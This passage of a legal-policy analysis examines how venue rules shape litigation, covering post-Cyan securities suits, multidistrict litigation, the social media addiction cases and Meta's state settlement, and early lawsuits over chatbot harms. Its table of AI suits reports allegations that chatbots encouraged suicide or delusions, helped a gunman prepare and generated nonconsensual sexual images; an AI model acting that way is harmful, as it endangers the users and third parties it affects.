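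Klausner and colleagues at Stanford Law School studied suits filed from 2011 through 2019, comparing those that investors brought only in state court with federal suits that contained only Section 11 claims. State judges granted 8 of 29 motions to dismiss (28 percent), and federal judges granted 13 of 33 (39 percent). That gap is not statistically significant, and three more state dismissals would have nearly closed it. The state rate was significantly lower when the researchers added cases that investors had filed in both systems.

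Most of the difference comes from California, whose judges denied 88 percent of motions to dismiss, or 82 percent excluding suits with a parallel federal case. The finding therefore applies more to California than to state courts in general.

New York's judges also disagreed about whether the 1995 Act's bar on early discovery applies in state court. Of the ten requests to delay discovery resolved by the end of 2019, judges granted four and denied four, and the parties agreed to the other two. Judge Borrock held that the text of the Act plainly covers state cases. Judge Schecter was not convinced of that but granted a delay because it served the Act's purpose. Judge Scarpulla refused twice, reasoning that a delay would undermine *Cyan*.

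An investor with a Section 11 claim in a New York court could therefore get the company's documents early or late, depending on the judge. But the judges did not consistently favor one side. Scarpulla also dismissed a suit against the dental supplier Dentsply Sirona because the complaint was not specific enough about what the company had known.

### Did weaker cases go to state court?

Klausner and colleagues believe that state courts' easier rules attracted weaker cases. They base this partly on settlement rates, which were almost the same for state-only suits (67 percent, 24 of 36) and federal-only suits (65 percent, 31 of 48). Federal suits had to survive stricter rules to reach a settlement, so the researchers infer that they were stronger to begin with.

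Their other evidence comes from suits that settled after a judge refused to dismiss them. They reason that by then the easier state rules no longer put extra pressure on the company, so the size of a settlement should reflect the strength of the case. They measured recoveries as a share of the investors' losses under the statute, which they estimated from the fall in the share price between the offering and the lawsuit.

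| Settlements after a denied motion to dismiss | State court | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Number of cases | 16 | 20 |
| Average share of losses recovered | 12.6% | 37.3% |
| Median share of losses recovered | 11% | 20% |
| Average settlement | $8.3 million | $21.1 million |
| Median settlement | $8.3 million | $7.8 million |

The shares support the researchers' view, but the median dollar amounts do not. A few very large federal settlements account for much of the gap in the averages. Across all settlements, including those reached before a ruling, the median recovery was 11 percent in both systems. The researchers call the implications for settlement size ambiguous, because easier rules should raise settlements while weaker cases should lower them. In an earlier version of the study, prepared in 2019 for PLUS, an association of liability insurance professionals, Klausner, Hegland and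 colleagues reported that state and federal settlements were roughly the same size.

Even a clear gap in recoveries would not show that lawyers sent weaker cases to state court. Suppose they filed the same mix of 100 cases in each system, and federal judges dismissed the weakest 39 while state judges dismissed the weakest 28. The remaining federal cases would be stronger on average and would settle for more. In a summary with the same title on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the researchers partly accept this and also treat the gap as evidence that state judges screen out fewer weak cases.

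The number of suits is better evidence. Cornerstone Research, an economic consulting firm, counts 29 class actions under the 1933 Act in 2017 and 69 in 2019 in its *Securities Class Action Filings 2026 Midyear Assessment* (2026), treating a federal suit and its parallel state suit as one. Klausner and colleagues found that a rise in public offerings could not explain the increase. Investors evidently brought cases after *Cyan* that they would not have brought before it.

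Those extra cases may have been weak, or they may have been good cases that the federal rules had kept out. Plaintiffs' lawyers have long argued that investors often can't prove what executives knew without seeing the company's documents. The extra cases were not noticeably smaller. According to Cornerstone Research, the median loss on the shares offered was about $161 million in both federal and state suits filed from 2016 through 2025. That figure measures the money at stake, not the merit of the claims.

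### Two lawsuits over the same shares

After *Cyan*, one law firm could sue a company in state court while another sued it in federal court over the same statements. No procedure combines a state case with a federal one. Federal dismissals usually come before the class is certified, and a dismissal at that stage does not bind the investors in the state case.

Klausner and colleagues counted 84 of these parallel pairs from 2011 through 2019, including 51 filed after *Cyan*. In 28 pairs, both cases had ended, and the company had settled at least one case in 23 of those (82 percent). They attribute the high settlement rate partly to California judges' reluctance to dismiss and partly to the cost of defending two suits at once.

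For example, a federal judge dismissed the Section 11 claim against the solar company Sunrun, but a California judge then refused to dismiss the same claim, and Sunrun settled the state case.

The 82 percent figure alone does not establish that legal costs forced companies to settle. A pair counts as settled if either case settles, so if each case independently had a two-thirds chance of settling, at least one would settle in 89 percent of pairs. Paired cases may also have stronger claims. Klausner and colleagues suspect that state-only suits are weak because no lawyer thought a federal version worth filing. By the same reasoning, a case that attracted two law firms was probably stronger than average.

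A more telling comparison is between state cases that were stayed, or put on hold, and those that were not. State judges granted 27 requests to stay a case because of its federal twin and refused 26. Among finished pairs, 9 of 13 settled (69 percent) when the state case was on hold, and 14 of 15 settled (93 percent) when it was not. The lower rate is close to the rate for single suits, as expected if the pressure to settle comes from fighting in two courts at once. These numbers are very small, and judges may have been more willing to stay some kinds of cases than others, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

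### Shopping among federal courts

Investors had another reason to shop for a court before *Cyan*, because the federal appeals courts interpreted the 1995 Act's "strong inference" requirement differently. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, adopted the strictest version in 1999, while the Second Circuit, which covers New York, was among the most lenient. These differences mattered in fraud suits under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which only federal courts can hear. Investors may bring those suits in any district where the company does business, so a lawyer could often have sued a California company in New York.

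Cox and colleagues found that few lawyers sought out circuits with lenient pleading standards. In class actions that ended in settlement, about 84 percent of suits were filed in the circuit where the company had its headquarters before the 1995 Act, and 82 percent afterward. Once the circuits had chosen their versions of the pleading requirement, investors filed about 14 percent of suits outside the home circuit, whether that circuit was strict, moderate or lenient. In a regression that also accounted for investors' losses, government investigations and the type of lead investor, the pleading standard had no significant effect on whether investors sued outside the home circuit.

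The most likely reason investors rarely sued away from a company's home district is that the company could undo the choice. A judge could transfer a single suit to the home district, and if investors sued in several districts, the JPML would probably send all the cases there. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Cox and colleagues that they rarely filed elsewhere because they wanted to avoid the delay. Investors filed away from home more often when their losses were small, perhaps because the company had less reason to fight over location. In 14 of the 34 suits filed away from home after the circuits had chosen their standards, at least one of the plaintiffs' law firms had its headquarters in the circuit where they sued.

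The study includes only settled cases, which is a significant weakness. It omits any weak cases that investors filed at home in the Ninth Circuit and judges dismissed, and any suits that lawyers decided not to bring because the home circuit was too strict. The regression also has no measure of case strength.

Still, differences between courts had little visible effect on where investors sued when companies could get a case moved back home, whereas after *Cyan*, when companies had no way to move a case out of state court, suits there multiplied within two years. Part of the reason may be that state and federal rules differed more than the rules of the federal circuits did, but companies' ability to undo investors' choice of court probably mattered a great deal.

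Judges' backgrounds may also have affected the rules investors faced. Cox and colleagues cite a study by Joseph Grundfest and Adam Pritchard, who found that a court's choice of pleading standard was related to which president had appointed its judges.

### How companies closed the state courts

Companies responded to *Cyan* by adding federal-forum provisions to their charters, the founding documents that bind a corporation and its shareholders. These provisions require investors to bring claims under the 1933 Act in federal court. If a shareholder sues in state court anyway, the company can ask the judge to dismiss the case.

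In *Salzberg v. Sciabacucchi*, decided in March 2020, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld these clauses. It held only that they are valid on their face, meaning not invalid in every situation, so a shareholder could still challenge how a particular clause was applied. Klausner and colleagues advised companies to adopt one but warned that courts elsewhere might refuse to enforce it. They preferred that Congress take state courts out of these cases altogether.

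State filings fell almost at once. Plaintiffs filed 29 state suits under the 1933 Act in the second half of 2019, 17 in the first half of 2020 and 6 in the second half. The table combines Cornerstone Research's filing counts with the numbers of companies going public from its *Securities Class Action Filings 2025 Year in Review*. The last column excludes shell companies created to buy other businesses.

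| Year | Class actions under the 1933 Act | Federal court only | State court only | Both | Share with a state suit | Companies going public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 29 | 13 | 3 | 13 | 55% | 106 |
| 2018 | 51 | 19 | 16 | 16 | 63% | 134 |
| 2019 | 69 | 16 | 28 | 25 | 77% | 113 |
| 2020 | 47 | 25 | 14 | 8 | 47% | 165 |
| 2021 | 37 | 25 | 7 | 5 | 32% | 311 |
| 2022 | 64 | 51 | 11 | 2 | 20% | 38 |
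| 2023 | 32 | 26 | 4 | 2 | 19% | 54 |
| 2024 | 22 | 17 | 4 | 1 | 23% | 72 |
| 2025 | 24 | 19 | 4 | 1 | 21% | 90 |
| 2026 (first half) | 11 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 18% | – |

A shortage of new share offerings can't explain this pattern. A record number of companies went public in 2021, and investors who sue over an initial offering usually do so about ten months later. The resulting suits arrived in 2022, when 51 of 64 were in federal court alone, up from 16 of 69 in 2019.

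The remaining suits also suggest that the charter clauses reduced state filings. From 2020 through 2025, 25 of the 35 suits filed in New York state courts were against foreign companies, many of which are probably not incorporated in Delaware. Cornerstone Research notes that state judges may dismiss these suits because of the clauses, and investors can then refile in federal court. Courts outside Delaware therefore seem to have honored the clauses more readily than Klausner and colleagues feared, although the filing counts don't show how often judges had to rule on them.

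Companies can still face large settlements after moving 1933 Act litigation to federal court. Cornerstone Research's *Record High Median Securities Class Action Settlement Amount* reports that the median settlement in cases based only on that statute more than tripled in 2025, to $32.5 million. Such cases made up only 12 percent of that year's securities class action settlements, so a few large ones could have raised the median substantially.

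### From investors to injured people

The Ohio family from the first section has an option much like the one *Cyan* gave investors. If the family sues in state court in San Francisco, the home-state defendant rule usually prevents the chatbot company from removing the case. The securities record suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers will use such an option quickly and often.

The easier pleading rules would help the family too, because California's standard applies to ordinary injury suits as well as securities cases. A family that has only its own conversation logs may struggle to explain how the company designed or tested the chatbot, so a more forgiving standard would give it a better chance of reaching discovery. But the automatic bar on early discovery applies only to securities suits, so the family would not face it in federal court and would gain less from choosing state court than investors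 did.

In other ways the choice of court matters more for the family. Section 11 in principle means the same thing in every court, but suing in California instead of Ohio could change the substantive law that governs the family's claim. Securities suits also provide very little evidence about juries, because only 22 federal securities class actions filed from 1997 through 2025, or 0.4 percent, reached trial.

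Settlement pressure would also work differently. Investors in parallel state and federal cases belong to the same class, so a company can usually end both cases by settling the federal one. The Ohio family's claim is its own, so settling it would not bind any other family. A developer facing hundreds of injury suits in state and federal courts may have to keep fighting in both even after a large settlement.

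The remedy that worked for companies, a charter provision specifying where shareholders can sue, is the least likely to carry over to AI. A judge can reasonably treat buying shares as consent to the charter. A chatbot user may have accepted terms of service that limit the choice of court or require arbitration, but someone whom that user injures has not agreed to anything. Congress could in theory send all of these claims to federal court, as Klausner and colleagues wanted it to do for Section 11. However, a national liability statute for AI would have to replace or accommodate the laws of fifty states.

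Investors also sue AI companies, but they rarely have a choice between state and federal court. Cornerstone Research counted 15 AI-related federal securities class actions in the first half of 2026. All included fraud claims under the 1934 Act, which only federal courts can hear, and just one also included a Section 11 claim.

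## How consistent are results when one judge handles many cases?

When thousands of people sue over the same product, their cases rarely stay with the judges who first received them. The JPML can send the federal cases to one judge as an MDL, and California can do the same with its state cases in a JCCP. Everyone in the group then gets the same ruling on shared questions, but that ruling depends on who the judge is. A federal judge and a state judge managing suits over the same product can also disagree, as they have in the litigation over social media's effects on young people, which is probably the closest parallel to the chatbot suits.

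### How the panel gathers cases

A party to any of the lawsuits can ask the panel to centralize them, and the panel can also act on its own. Lawyers in the other cases file responses saying whether they want an MDL and which district they prefer. The panel then hears brief arguments, usually at a session held every two months. It has to decide whether the cases share questions of fact, whether transferring them would be convenient for the parties and witnesses, and whether it would make the litigation fairer and more efficient.

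If the panel agrees, it names the district and the judge in the same order. The receiving court must consent, but the statute gives no criteria for choosing it. In its orders, the panel tends to mention where the company and its documents are, how many cases are already there, and how much experience the judge has. Later federal suits over the same product follow almost automatically, because the panel's clerk issues a conditional transfer order that takes effect unless a party objects within seven days.

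Nobody can appeal the panel's refusal to centralize cases. A party that opposes a transfer can only ask an appeals court for an extraordinary writ, which these courts seldom grant.

The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation granted 19 motions to centralize cases and denied 14 in the year to September 2025, according to its *Statistical Analysis of Multidistrict Litigation Under 28 U.S.C. § 1407*. Once the panel has chosen a judge, most later plaintiffs file directly in that judge's district. They filed 36,337 cases this way during the year, while the panel transferred 1,398, so transfers account for little of the growth in these cases.

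Multidistrict litigation has put a very large number of claims in a few courtrooms, as the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *MDL Statistics Report* (2026) shows for early August.

| MDL | Federal court | Cases pending |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson & Johnson talcum powder | New Jersey | 68,914 |
| Bard hernia mesh | Southern Ohio | 23,321 |
| Firefighting foam | South Carolina | 15,246 |
| Hair relaxers | Northern Illinois | 11,779 |
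| Proton-pump inhibitors (heartburn drugs) | New Jersey | 11,321 |
| Social media harm to young people | Northern California | 3,137 |
| OpenAI copyright | Southern New York | 19 |
| All 162 MDLs | 51 districts | 205,540 |

The judges in the first five rows handle 64 percent of all pending MDL cases, and the 21 largest MDLs contain 94 percent. The Northern District of California has 19 MDLs, more than any other district. They include the injury litigation against Uber, Lyft, the gaming company Roblox and the social media companies.

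### What the judge controls

In a large MDL, the judge first appoints a small group of lawyers to take depositions, hire experts and argue motions for all the plaintiffs. A plaintiff's own lawyer may have little to do until the case settles or returns to its original court. The lead lawyers usually receive a share of what the other plaintiffs recover, on terms the judge sets.

The judge then makes rulings that can end the litigation or allow it to continue, deciding whether the complaints state a valid claim, which documents the company must hand over, and whether the plaintiffs' experts can testify. If some cases survive, the judge usually schedules trials of sample cases, called bellwether trials, to help both sides estimate what the rest are worth.

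The judge also pushes the parties to settle, but has limited formal power over a settlement. A judge must approve a class action settlement, but in most injury MDLs each plaintiff can accept or refuse the company's offer. Refusing is rarely attractive because it may mean waiting years for a trial.

The cases are then supposed to return to their home courts for trial, but few do. In *Lexecon v. Milberg Weiss* (1998), the Supreme Court held that an MDL judge cannot keep a transferred case for trial, although the parties can agree to a trial in the MDL court. Of the about 1.11 million cases that left the MDL system between 1968 and September 2025, the panel sent back 17,678, or 1.6 percent. The MDL over 3M's military earplugs alone has taken in 391,225 cases, of which two remain.

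The 1.6 percent figure somewhat understates how often cases go to plaintiffs' home courts. The panel can only send back cases that it transferred, and most plaintiffs file directly in the MDL court. Those plaintiffs need an ordinary transfer to get a trial at home, and the panel's remand count does not include those transfers. The panel has sent back 6 percent of the 289,636 cases it transferred. Even so, most of these plaintiffs will have no judge other than the MDL judge.

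The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure had no rule specifically for multidistrict litigation (MDL) until Rule 16.1 took effect on December 1, 2025. Under the rule, an MDL judge should hold an early management conference and order the lawyers to submit a report beforehand. The report has to cover matters such as how to choose the leading lawyers, how to handle directly filed cases, and how the two sides will exchange the factual basis for their claims and defenses. This last item responds to a common complaint from companies that many MDL plaintiffs never used the product or never had the injury.

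The rule will probably make the first months of different MDLs look more alike. But it leaves the main decisions to the judge and uses "should" rather than "must", so two judges could follow it and still reach opposite conclusions about experts or sample trials.

### Which side gets the court it wants?

Since the panel's choice matters so much, both sides lobby hard over it. *Party Preferences in Multidistrict Litigation*, a study in the *California Law Review*, examined every MDL the panel created from 2012 through 2016. When plaintiffs and defendants agreed on a district, the panel very often chose it. When they disagreed, it sided with each about equally often. The study found no sign that the panel used its appointments for partisan ends.

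This is somewhat reassuring, because consistent favoritism toward companies or injured people would have shown up in those figures. But each side decides what to ask for with the panel in mind, and a party that expects to lose may propose a compromise district and then count as a winner. The study's conclusion is cautious, noting that equal treatment in form may not be equal in substance. The split also excludes cases that the panel refused to centralize.

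The lawsuits over OpenAI's use of copyrighted text show how hard it can be to say who won a dispute over venue. By early 2025, authors and news organizations had filed about a dozen suits in San Francisco and New York, accusing OpenAI and its partner Microsoft of training language models on their work without permission. OpenAI asked the Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation to centralize the suits in the Northern District of California, where it is based. Most plaintiffs objected that their cases were too different. In April 2025, the panel centralized the suits but sent them to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who already had the New York cases.

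OpenAI therefore got its single judge but not its preferred court, and the California authors got neither. Because copyright is federal law, the move may also have changed which precedents applied. Authors who had sued in San Francisco under the Ninth Circuit's reading of fair use, the main defense in these cases, may have had to argue under the Second Circuit's reading instead.

Judge Stein's control of the cases soon affected ChatGPT users who were not parties to them. In 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang, who handles discovery for the MDL, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. She later ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million anonymized conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026. Without the MDL, OpenAI might have faced several conflicting orders about the same records instead of one that covered a very large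 number of users. As new suits arrived, the MDL grew from 13 pending cases in September 2025 to 19 in August 2026.

Cases against other AI developers stayed outside the MDL, and two of them show the kind of inconsistency it was meant to prevent. In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled two days apart on whether training a model on books was fair use. Judge William Alsup, in a suit against Anthropic, found that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence, but wrote that similar training would be illegal in many circumstances. He thought Alsup had paid too little attention to how a flood of AI-written books could harm the market for the originals.

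### Two judges, one set of claims

The social media litigation is a better guide to injury suits. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that the federal MDL and the California JCCP have each drawn more than 3,000 cases. The plaintiffs say that Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), Google's YouTube, TikTok and Snap designed their platforms to addict children, causing depression, eating disorders and other harm. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers manages the federal cases from Oakland, and Judge Carolyn Kuhl manages the state cases in Los Angeles.

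Many of the plaintiffs in the Los Angeles cases live elsewhere. Kuhl scheduled two of their cases for trial in November 2026, those of Kadence, from Mississippi, and Shawna, from Illinois. The companies are based in California or run their American business from there, so these plaintiffs could choose to sue there, as the Ohio family could in the chatbot example.

Both judges had to decide early whether the claims were valid. The companies relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal statute that shields online platforms from liability for content their users post. They also argued that an app is a service and so cannot be a defective "product". The judges ruled within about a month of each other in the fall of 2023, and the school districts' claims came up the following year.

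| Question | Kuhl (state court) | Gonzalez Rogers (federal court) |
|---|---|---|
| Can strict product liability apply to a social media platform? | No | Yes, for some features |
| Does Section 230 block claims over addictive design? | Not at this stage, if the harm comes from the design and not from what other users post | Yes for some features, no for others |
| Can school districts recover the costs of students' problems? | No | Yes, in large part |

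Kuhl considered the platforms unlike the physical goods for which courts created strict liability, but she allowed the users' negligence claims. Gonzalez Rogers rejected what she saw as an all-or-nothing approach and asked whether each feature resembled a physical product. She found that weak parental controls and poor age checks could count as product defects, but that Section 230 barred design claims over other features, including endless feeds, recommendation algorithms, and the absence of default time limits and nighttime blocks. Plaintiffs could still argue that the companies should have warned users about the dangers.

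Different state laws in the two proceedings might partly explain the disagreement over product liability, but they can't explain the one over Section 230, because that statute is the same everywhere. Gonzalez Rogers must follow the Ninth Circuit's decisions on Section 230, and Kuhl must follow those of California's higher courts. Neither judge is bound by the other's appeals courts, so only the U.S. Supreme Court could require both to follow the same interpretation.

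For school districts, the choice of court decided whether their claims could proceed. Kuhl dismissed the claims in June 2024, and Gonzalez Rogers let most of them go ahead that October. More than 1,600 districts have sued, according to *Taken for a Googley Ride* (Boninger, 2026). Breathitt County in rural Kentucky was due to go to trial first, but all four companies settled in May 2026. Meta paid the largest share, The Next Web reported in *Social media companies paid a school district more than its annual budget*.

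The rulings' effect on individual users is harder to judge. Kuhl's reading of the law gave them fewer legal theories than Gonzalez Rogers's did, but let them put more of the platforms' design before a jury. No individual's case in the federal MDL has reached a verdict, so there is nothing to compare with the results in Los Angeles.

### Sample trials that never finish

The first sample case in Los Angeles went to trial in February 2026, after Snap and TikTok settled. A jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a 20-year-old woman known as K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child, and returned a $6 million verdict against them. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge refused to overturn it. Meta is appealing.

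Since then, no other individual's sample case has reached a verdict. TikTok, YouTube and Snap settled with a plaintiff whose trial was set for July, and the plaintiff then dropped the claim against Meta. Kadence and Shawna's joint case came closer to a verdict. TikTok and YouTube settled with them some weeks before trial, and Meta settled during jury selection, as Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* describes. Snap, the last defendant, settled the following Monday, November 2. The terms are confidential.

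The law professor Eric Goldman told Bansal that these settlements defeat the purpose of sample trials, since the parties have removed themselves from the sample. Gregory Dickinson, another law professor, thinks the companies have decent defenses, especially on whether a particular feature caused a particular person's illness, but would rather pay than trust a jury with such a subtle argument.

The few verdicts that remain are unrepresentative, because companies can settle the cases they most fear losing. K.G.M.'s case may be an exception, since Meta and Google may not yet have known how a jury would react. Either way, one verdict can't support an estimate for thousands of people with different histories and illnesses. Multiplying the $6 million award by the roughly 6,000 coordinated cases probably gives too high a total, $36 billion, because few of those claims are likely to be as strong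 as one that lawyers picked to go first.

The lawyers who negotiate the confidential settlements know what the companies paid and can use this in the next negotiation, but a family deciding where to sue doesn't have this information.

The terms of a test case settlement can also spread to other cases. Boninger warned that Breathitt's agreement with Google could become a template for hundreds of other districts. She says it entrenches Google's products in the schools and releases the company from responsibility for possible future harm to the district's community. Breathitt negotiated only for itself, and no judge had to consider whether the terms suited the other 1,600 districts.

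### The states' settlement with Meta

The largest result so far came from a joint suit that twenty-nine states filed against Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had misled the public about the dangers of its platforms and collected data from children under 13. They filed directly in the Northern District of California, so Gonzalez Rogers could preside over the trial as well as the pretrial stages.

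In June 2026, the judge refused to decide most of the case without a trial. She found real factual disputes over deception, harmful design and what Meta knew about its youngest users, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). The trial of four states' claims opened on August 18 with an advisory jury, which gives the judge an opinion on the facts but leaves the decision to her.

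The size of the potential penalty was highly uncertain. Law360's *Judge Decries 'Extreme' Penalty Bids In Social Media MDL* describes a hearing at which Gonzalez Rogers called a figure of $1.4 trillion "unreasonable" and Meta's estimate of $4 million "not even a slap on the hand." The higher figure is 350,000 times the lower one. With so little guidance from the law, the judge's sense of a suitable penalty could have mattered more than any testimony.

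Meta settled on August 26, in the second week of the trial. News reports gave the amount as $16.7 billion, $17 billion, $17.1 billion or $18 billion. Becker's Behavioral Health breaks down the total in a way that explains most of the differences:

| Part of the settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed payments over ten years | about $11.7 billion |
| Further payments if rival platforms accept comparable safety terms and payments | up to about $5 billion |
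| Separate settlement of a 2018 data-privacy dispute (Cambridge Analytica) | $459.3 million |
| Maximum | about $17.1 billion |

The guaranteed part, including the privacy settlement, is about $12 billion, or roughly $1.2 billion a year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to the Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026).

Meta must also change its platforms. The California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists a default limit of two hours a day for users under 18 and a default block from midnight to 6 a.m. Only a parent can lift either restriction. If other platforms agree to similar terms, the limit drops to one hour and the block grows to nine hours. An independent auditor will check that Meta complies.

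Gonzalez Rogers had ruled in 2023 that Section 230 prevented individual users from suing over the lack of these same two features. The states relied on other laws, mainly consumer protection and children's privacy laws, and a company that wants to end a trial can agree to more than a judge could order. So litigation could still lead to changes that her ruling had kept individual plaintiffs from suing for.

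The settlement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, including many that had not joined the federal suit. Tennessee had chosen to sue in its own state court, and the deal ended its trial partway through. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms too weak. Texas is also missing from California's list of participants.

New Mexico stayed out of the settlement because it had already won in its own court. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) reports that a jury there imposed $375 million in penalties in March, and that the judge added $567 million in August. The $942 million total is about $450 for each of the state's 2.1 million residents. California will receive at most $2.1 billion from the settlement, or a little over $50 per resident.

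The eightfold difference is an imperfect measure of venue variance. New Mexico's case also included claims that Meta had concealed child sexual exploitation, and Meta disputes the verdict and may get the award reduced. The settling states accepted a guaranteed payment instead of risking a loss at trial, so a fair comparison would have to include states that might have gone to trial and received nothing.

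The New Mexico judge also ordered a limit for minors of 90 hours a month, about three hours a day, along with warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots. If both the order and the settlement stand, Meta will have to follow different rules for teenagers in neighboring states.

### When one judge is wrong

The settlement shows how quickly one judge's decision can take effect across the country. Gonzalez Rogers told the lawyers that she had received the agreement at 6 a.m. and was inclined to grant it, according to the Daily Journal. She approved it within hours, after questioning the lawyers about its details. A judge can approve a deal like this if it is fair, reasonable and lawful, even if it isn't the best available. In their *Joint Motion to Enter Consent Judgment* (2026), the states and Meta pointed to more than two years of negotiation and to a Ninth Circuit precedent that presumes such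 agreements valid. Both sides wanted the deal, so neither had reason to appeal.

JURIST notes that the agreement does not release claims by individuals or school districts, so the people most affected kept their rights. Rulings on shared legal questions or on experts do not protect them in this way.

Centralizing cases before one judge makes their total value harder to predict. Suppose 10,000 people sue over a product. Each claim is worth $100,000 if the plaintiffs' experts can testify and nothing if they can't, and any given judge has a 60 percent chance of letting them testify. If 100 judges each take 100 claims and decide independently, the claims together will usually be worth between $500 million and $700 million. If one judge takes them all, they will be worth either $1 billion or nothing. The average is $600 million in both cases.

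One judge treats plaintiffs with the same evidence alike, which is fairer than having them win or lose according to which of the 100 judges they drew. Centralization also avoids arguing the same motion 100 times, and a judge who spends years on one subject may understand the science better than 100 judges who each spend a week on it. But both sides face a much wider range of total outcomes. The example exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because real judges read one another's opinions and often follow them.

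Appeals could correct a bad ruling, but the opportunity depends on which side lost. If an MDL judge dismisses the cases, the plaintiffs can appeal immediately, though the appeal can take years. The one in the federal Zantac cases was still undecided more than three years after the ruling. If the judge lets the cases continue, the company normally has to wait for a final judgment to appeal. Appealing earlier requires permission from both the trial judge and the appeals court, or an extraordinary writ. The company often settles before final judgment, so no appeals court reviews the ruling.

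Companies therefore have good reason to say that MDL judges' errors in favor of plaintiffs go uncorrected, though companies that settle contribute to the problem. Meta's appeal from the K.G.M. verdict could let California's appeals courts review Kuhl's approach to Section 230, but each later settlement removes another opportunity for review.

### How federal and state judges work together

A federal MDL judge and a state judge can't overrule each other, and federal law generally forbids federal judges from halting state proceedings. So the judges cooperate voluntarily. They talk by phone, try to avoid conflicting trial dates, and let lawyers in both proceedings use the same documents and depositions, so that a company's engineer testifies only once. Sometimes a federal and a state judge sit together to hear the same experts and then write separate opinions. Rule 16.1 encourages cooperation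 by requiring the lawyers' first report to list related cases in other courts and suggest how to coordinate with them.

Coordination between federal and state judges works best for scheduling and evidence, where both want to avoid waste. Judges who share a record can still disagree about the law, and the disagreement can be easier to see because the facts are the same. Information also moves between the two systems without the judges' help. The companies settled with Breathitt County in federal court after a state jury in Los Angeles had shown what a verdict against them might look like.

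Chatbot developers could soon face the same arrangement. California already coordinates its ChatGPT suits in a JCCP, and a 2026 petition asked the federal panel to centralize suits over AI harm. With one judge in charge of each group, a chatbot could count as a product in one court but not in the other, even if both judges had read the same conversations.

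## Where have lawsuits over AI harm been filed so far?

Since late 2025, people who blame a chatbot for a death or injury have tended to sue in California, where OpenAI and several of its rivals have their headquarters. State attorneys general suing OpenAI have instead filed in their own states' courts. The table shows the main groups of suits up to the start of December 2026, excluding copyright and securities cases. It is incomplete because no public index covers every state court, arbitration is private, and the easiest suits to find are those that a law firm announced.

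| Suits | First filed | Court | Who sued | What they allege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI cases, including *Garcia* | October 2024 | Federal courts in Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York | Families of young users | A defective app harmed or killed a child |
| ChatGPT Product Liability Cases | August 2025 | California state court | Users, users' families and a murdered woman's estate | ChatGPT encouraged suicide or delusions |
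| Florida State University shooting | 2026 | Federal court in Florida | Victims' families | ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare |
| Tumbler Ridge shooting | 2026 | Federal court in Northern California | Canadian victims and families | OpenAI failed to warn police about a dangerous user |
| Grok images of adults | January 2026 | Federal courts in California and New York | Women shown in the images | Grok made sexual images of them without consent |
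| Grok images of children | 2026 | Federal courts in California and Arkansas | Minors and their families | Grok turned their photographs into abuse material |
| States against OpenAI | June 2026 | State courts in nine states | Attorneys general | OpenAI misled the public about safety |
| Children's data | October 2026 | Federal court in Northern California | A mother and her two children, for a proposed class | OpenAI wrongly acquired children's data |

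### *Garcia* and its settlement

In October 2024, Megan Garcia filed a lawsuit in federal court in Orlando, Florida, over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. Sewell, who was from Orlando, had killed himself that February after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose users chat with invented characters. Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders, and Google, which had rehired the founders and licensed their technology.

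The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes and that an app is not a product. In May 2025 Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. She treated the app as a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas the characters expressed. Google stayed in the case as an alleged component supplier.

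Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her ruling, like any federal trial judge's, does not bind other judges, even in the same courthouse. The Eleventh Circuit could have adopted or rejected her First Amendment reasoning in a decision binding on every federal trial judge in Florida, Georgia and Alabama. But the companies would normally have had to wait for a final judgment to appeal.

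In January 2026 the two sides told the court that they had agreed to settle, so the court never issued that judgment. Character.AI and Google settled with families in Texas, Colorado and New York at the same time. They kept the terms confidential.

A settlement sets no precedent because it is a contract. Garcia gave up her claims in return for whatever the companies promised, and no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused her son's death. The next family to sue has to prove both points, and under the rules of evidence, its lawyers generally can't use the settlement to show that the company was at fault. They can still cite Conway's opinion as one judge's view.

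### The move to California's state courts

The two organizations that brought *Garcia*, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project (now Tech Justice Law), had six suits against Character.AI pending in federal courts by November 2025. All were outside California, although Character Technologies is based there. When the same lawyers sued OpenAI, they filed only in California state courts.

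Seven suits filed on November 6, 2025 went to California courts, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. None of the seven users had lived in California. Zane Shamblin was from Texas, Amaurie Lacey from Georgia, Joshua Enneking from Florida, Joe Ceccanti from Oregon, Jacob Irwin from Wisconsin, Hannah Madden from North Carolina and Allan Brooks from Ontario. Each suit had an obvious court closer to home, and Enneking's mother could have sued in Florida, where Conway had just ruled for Garcia.

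As in the first section's Ohio example, OpenAI could have moved a suit from a Georgia state court to federal court, but the home-state defendant rule usually prevents this when the suit is filed in state court in San Francisco. The suits also name OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who lives in California. That adds another local defendant in case a judge traces one of OpenAI's limited liability companies to owners in a different state.

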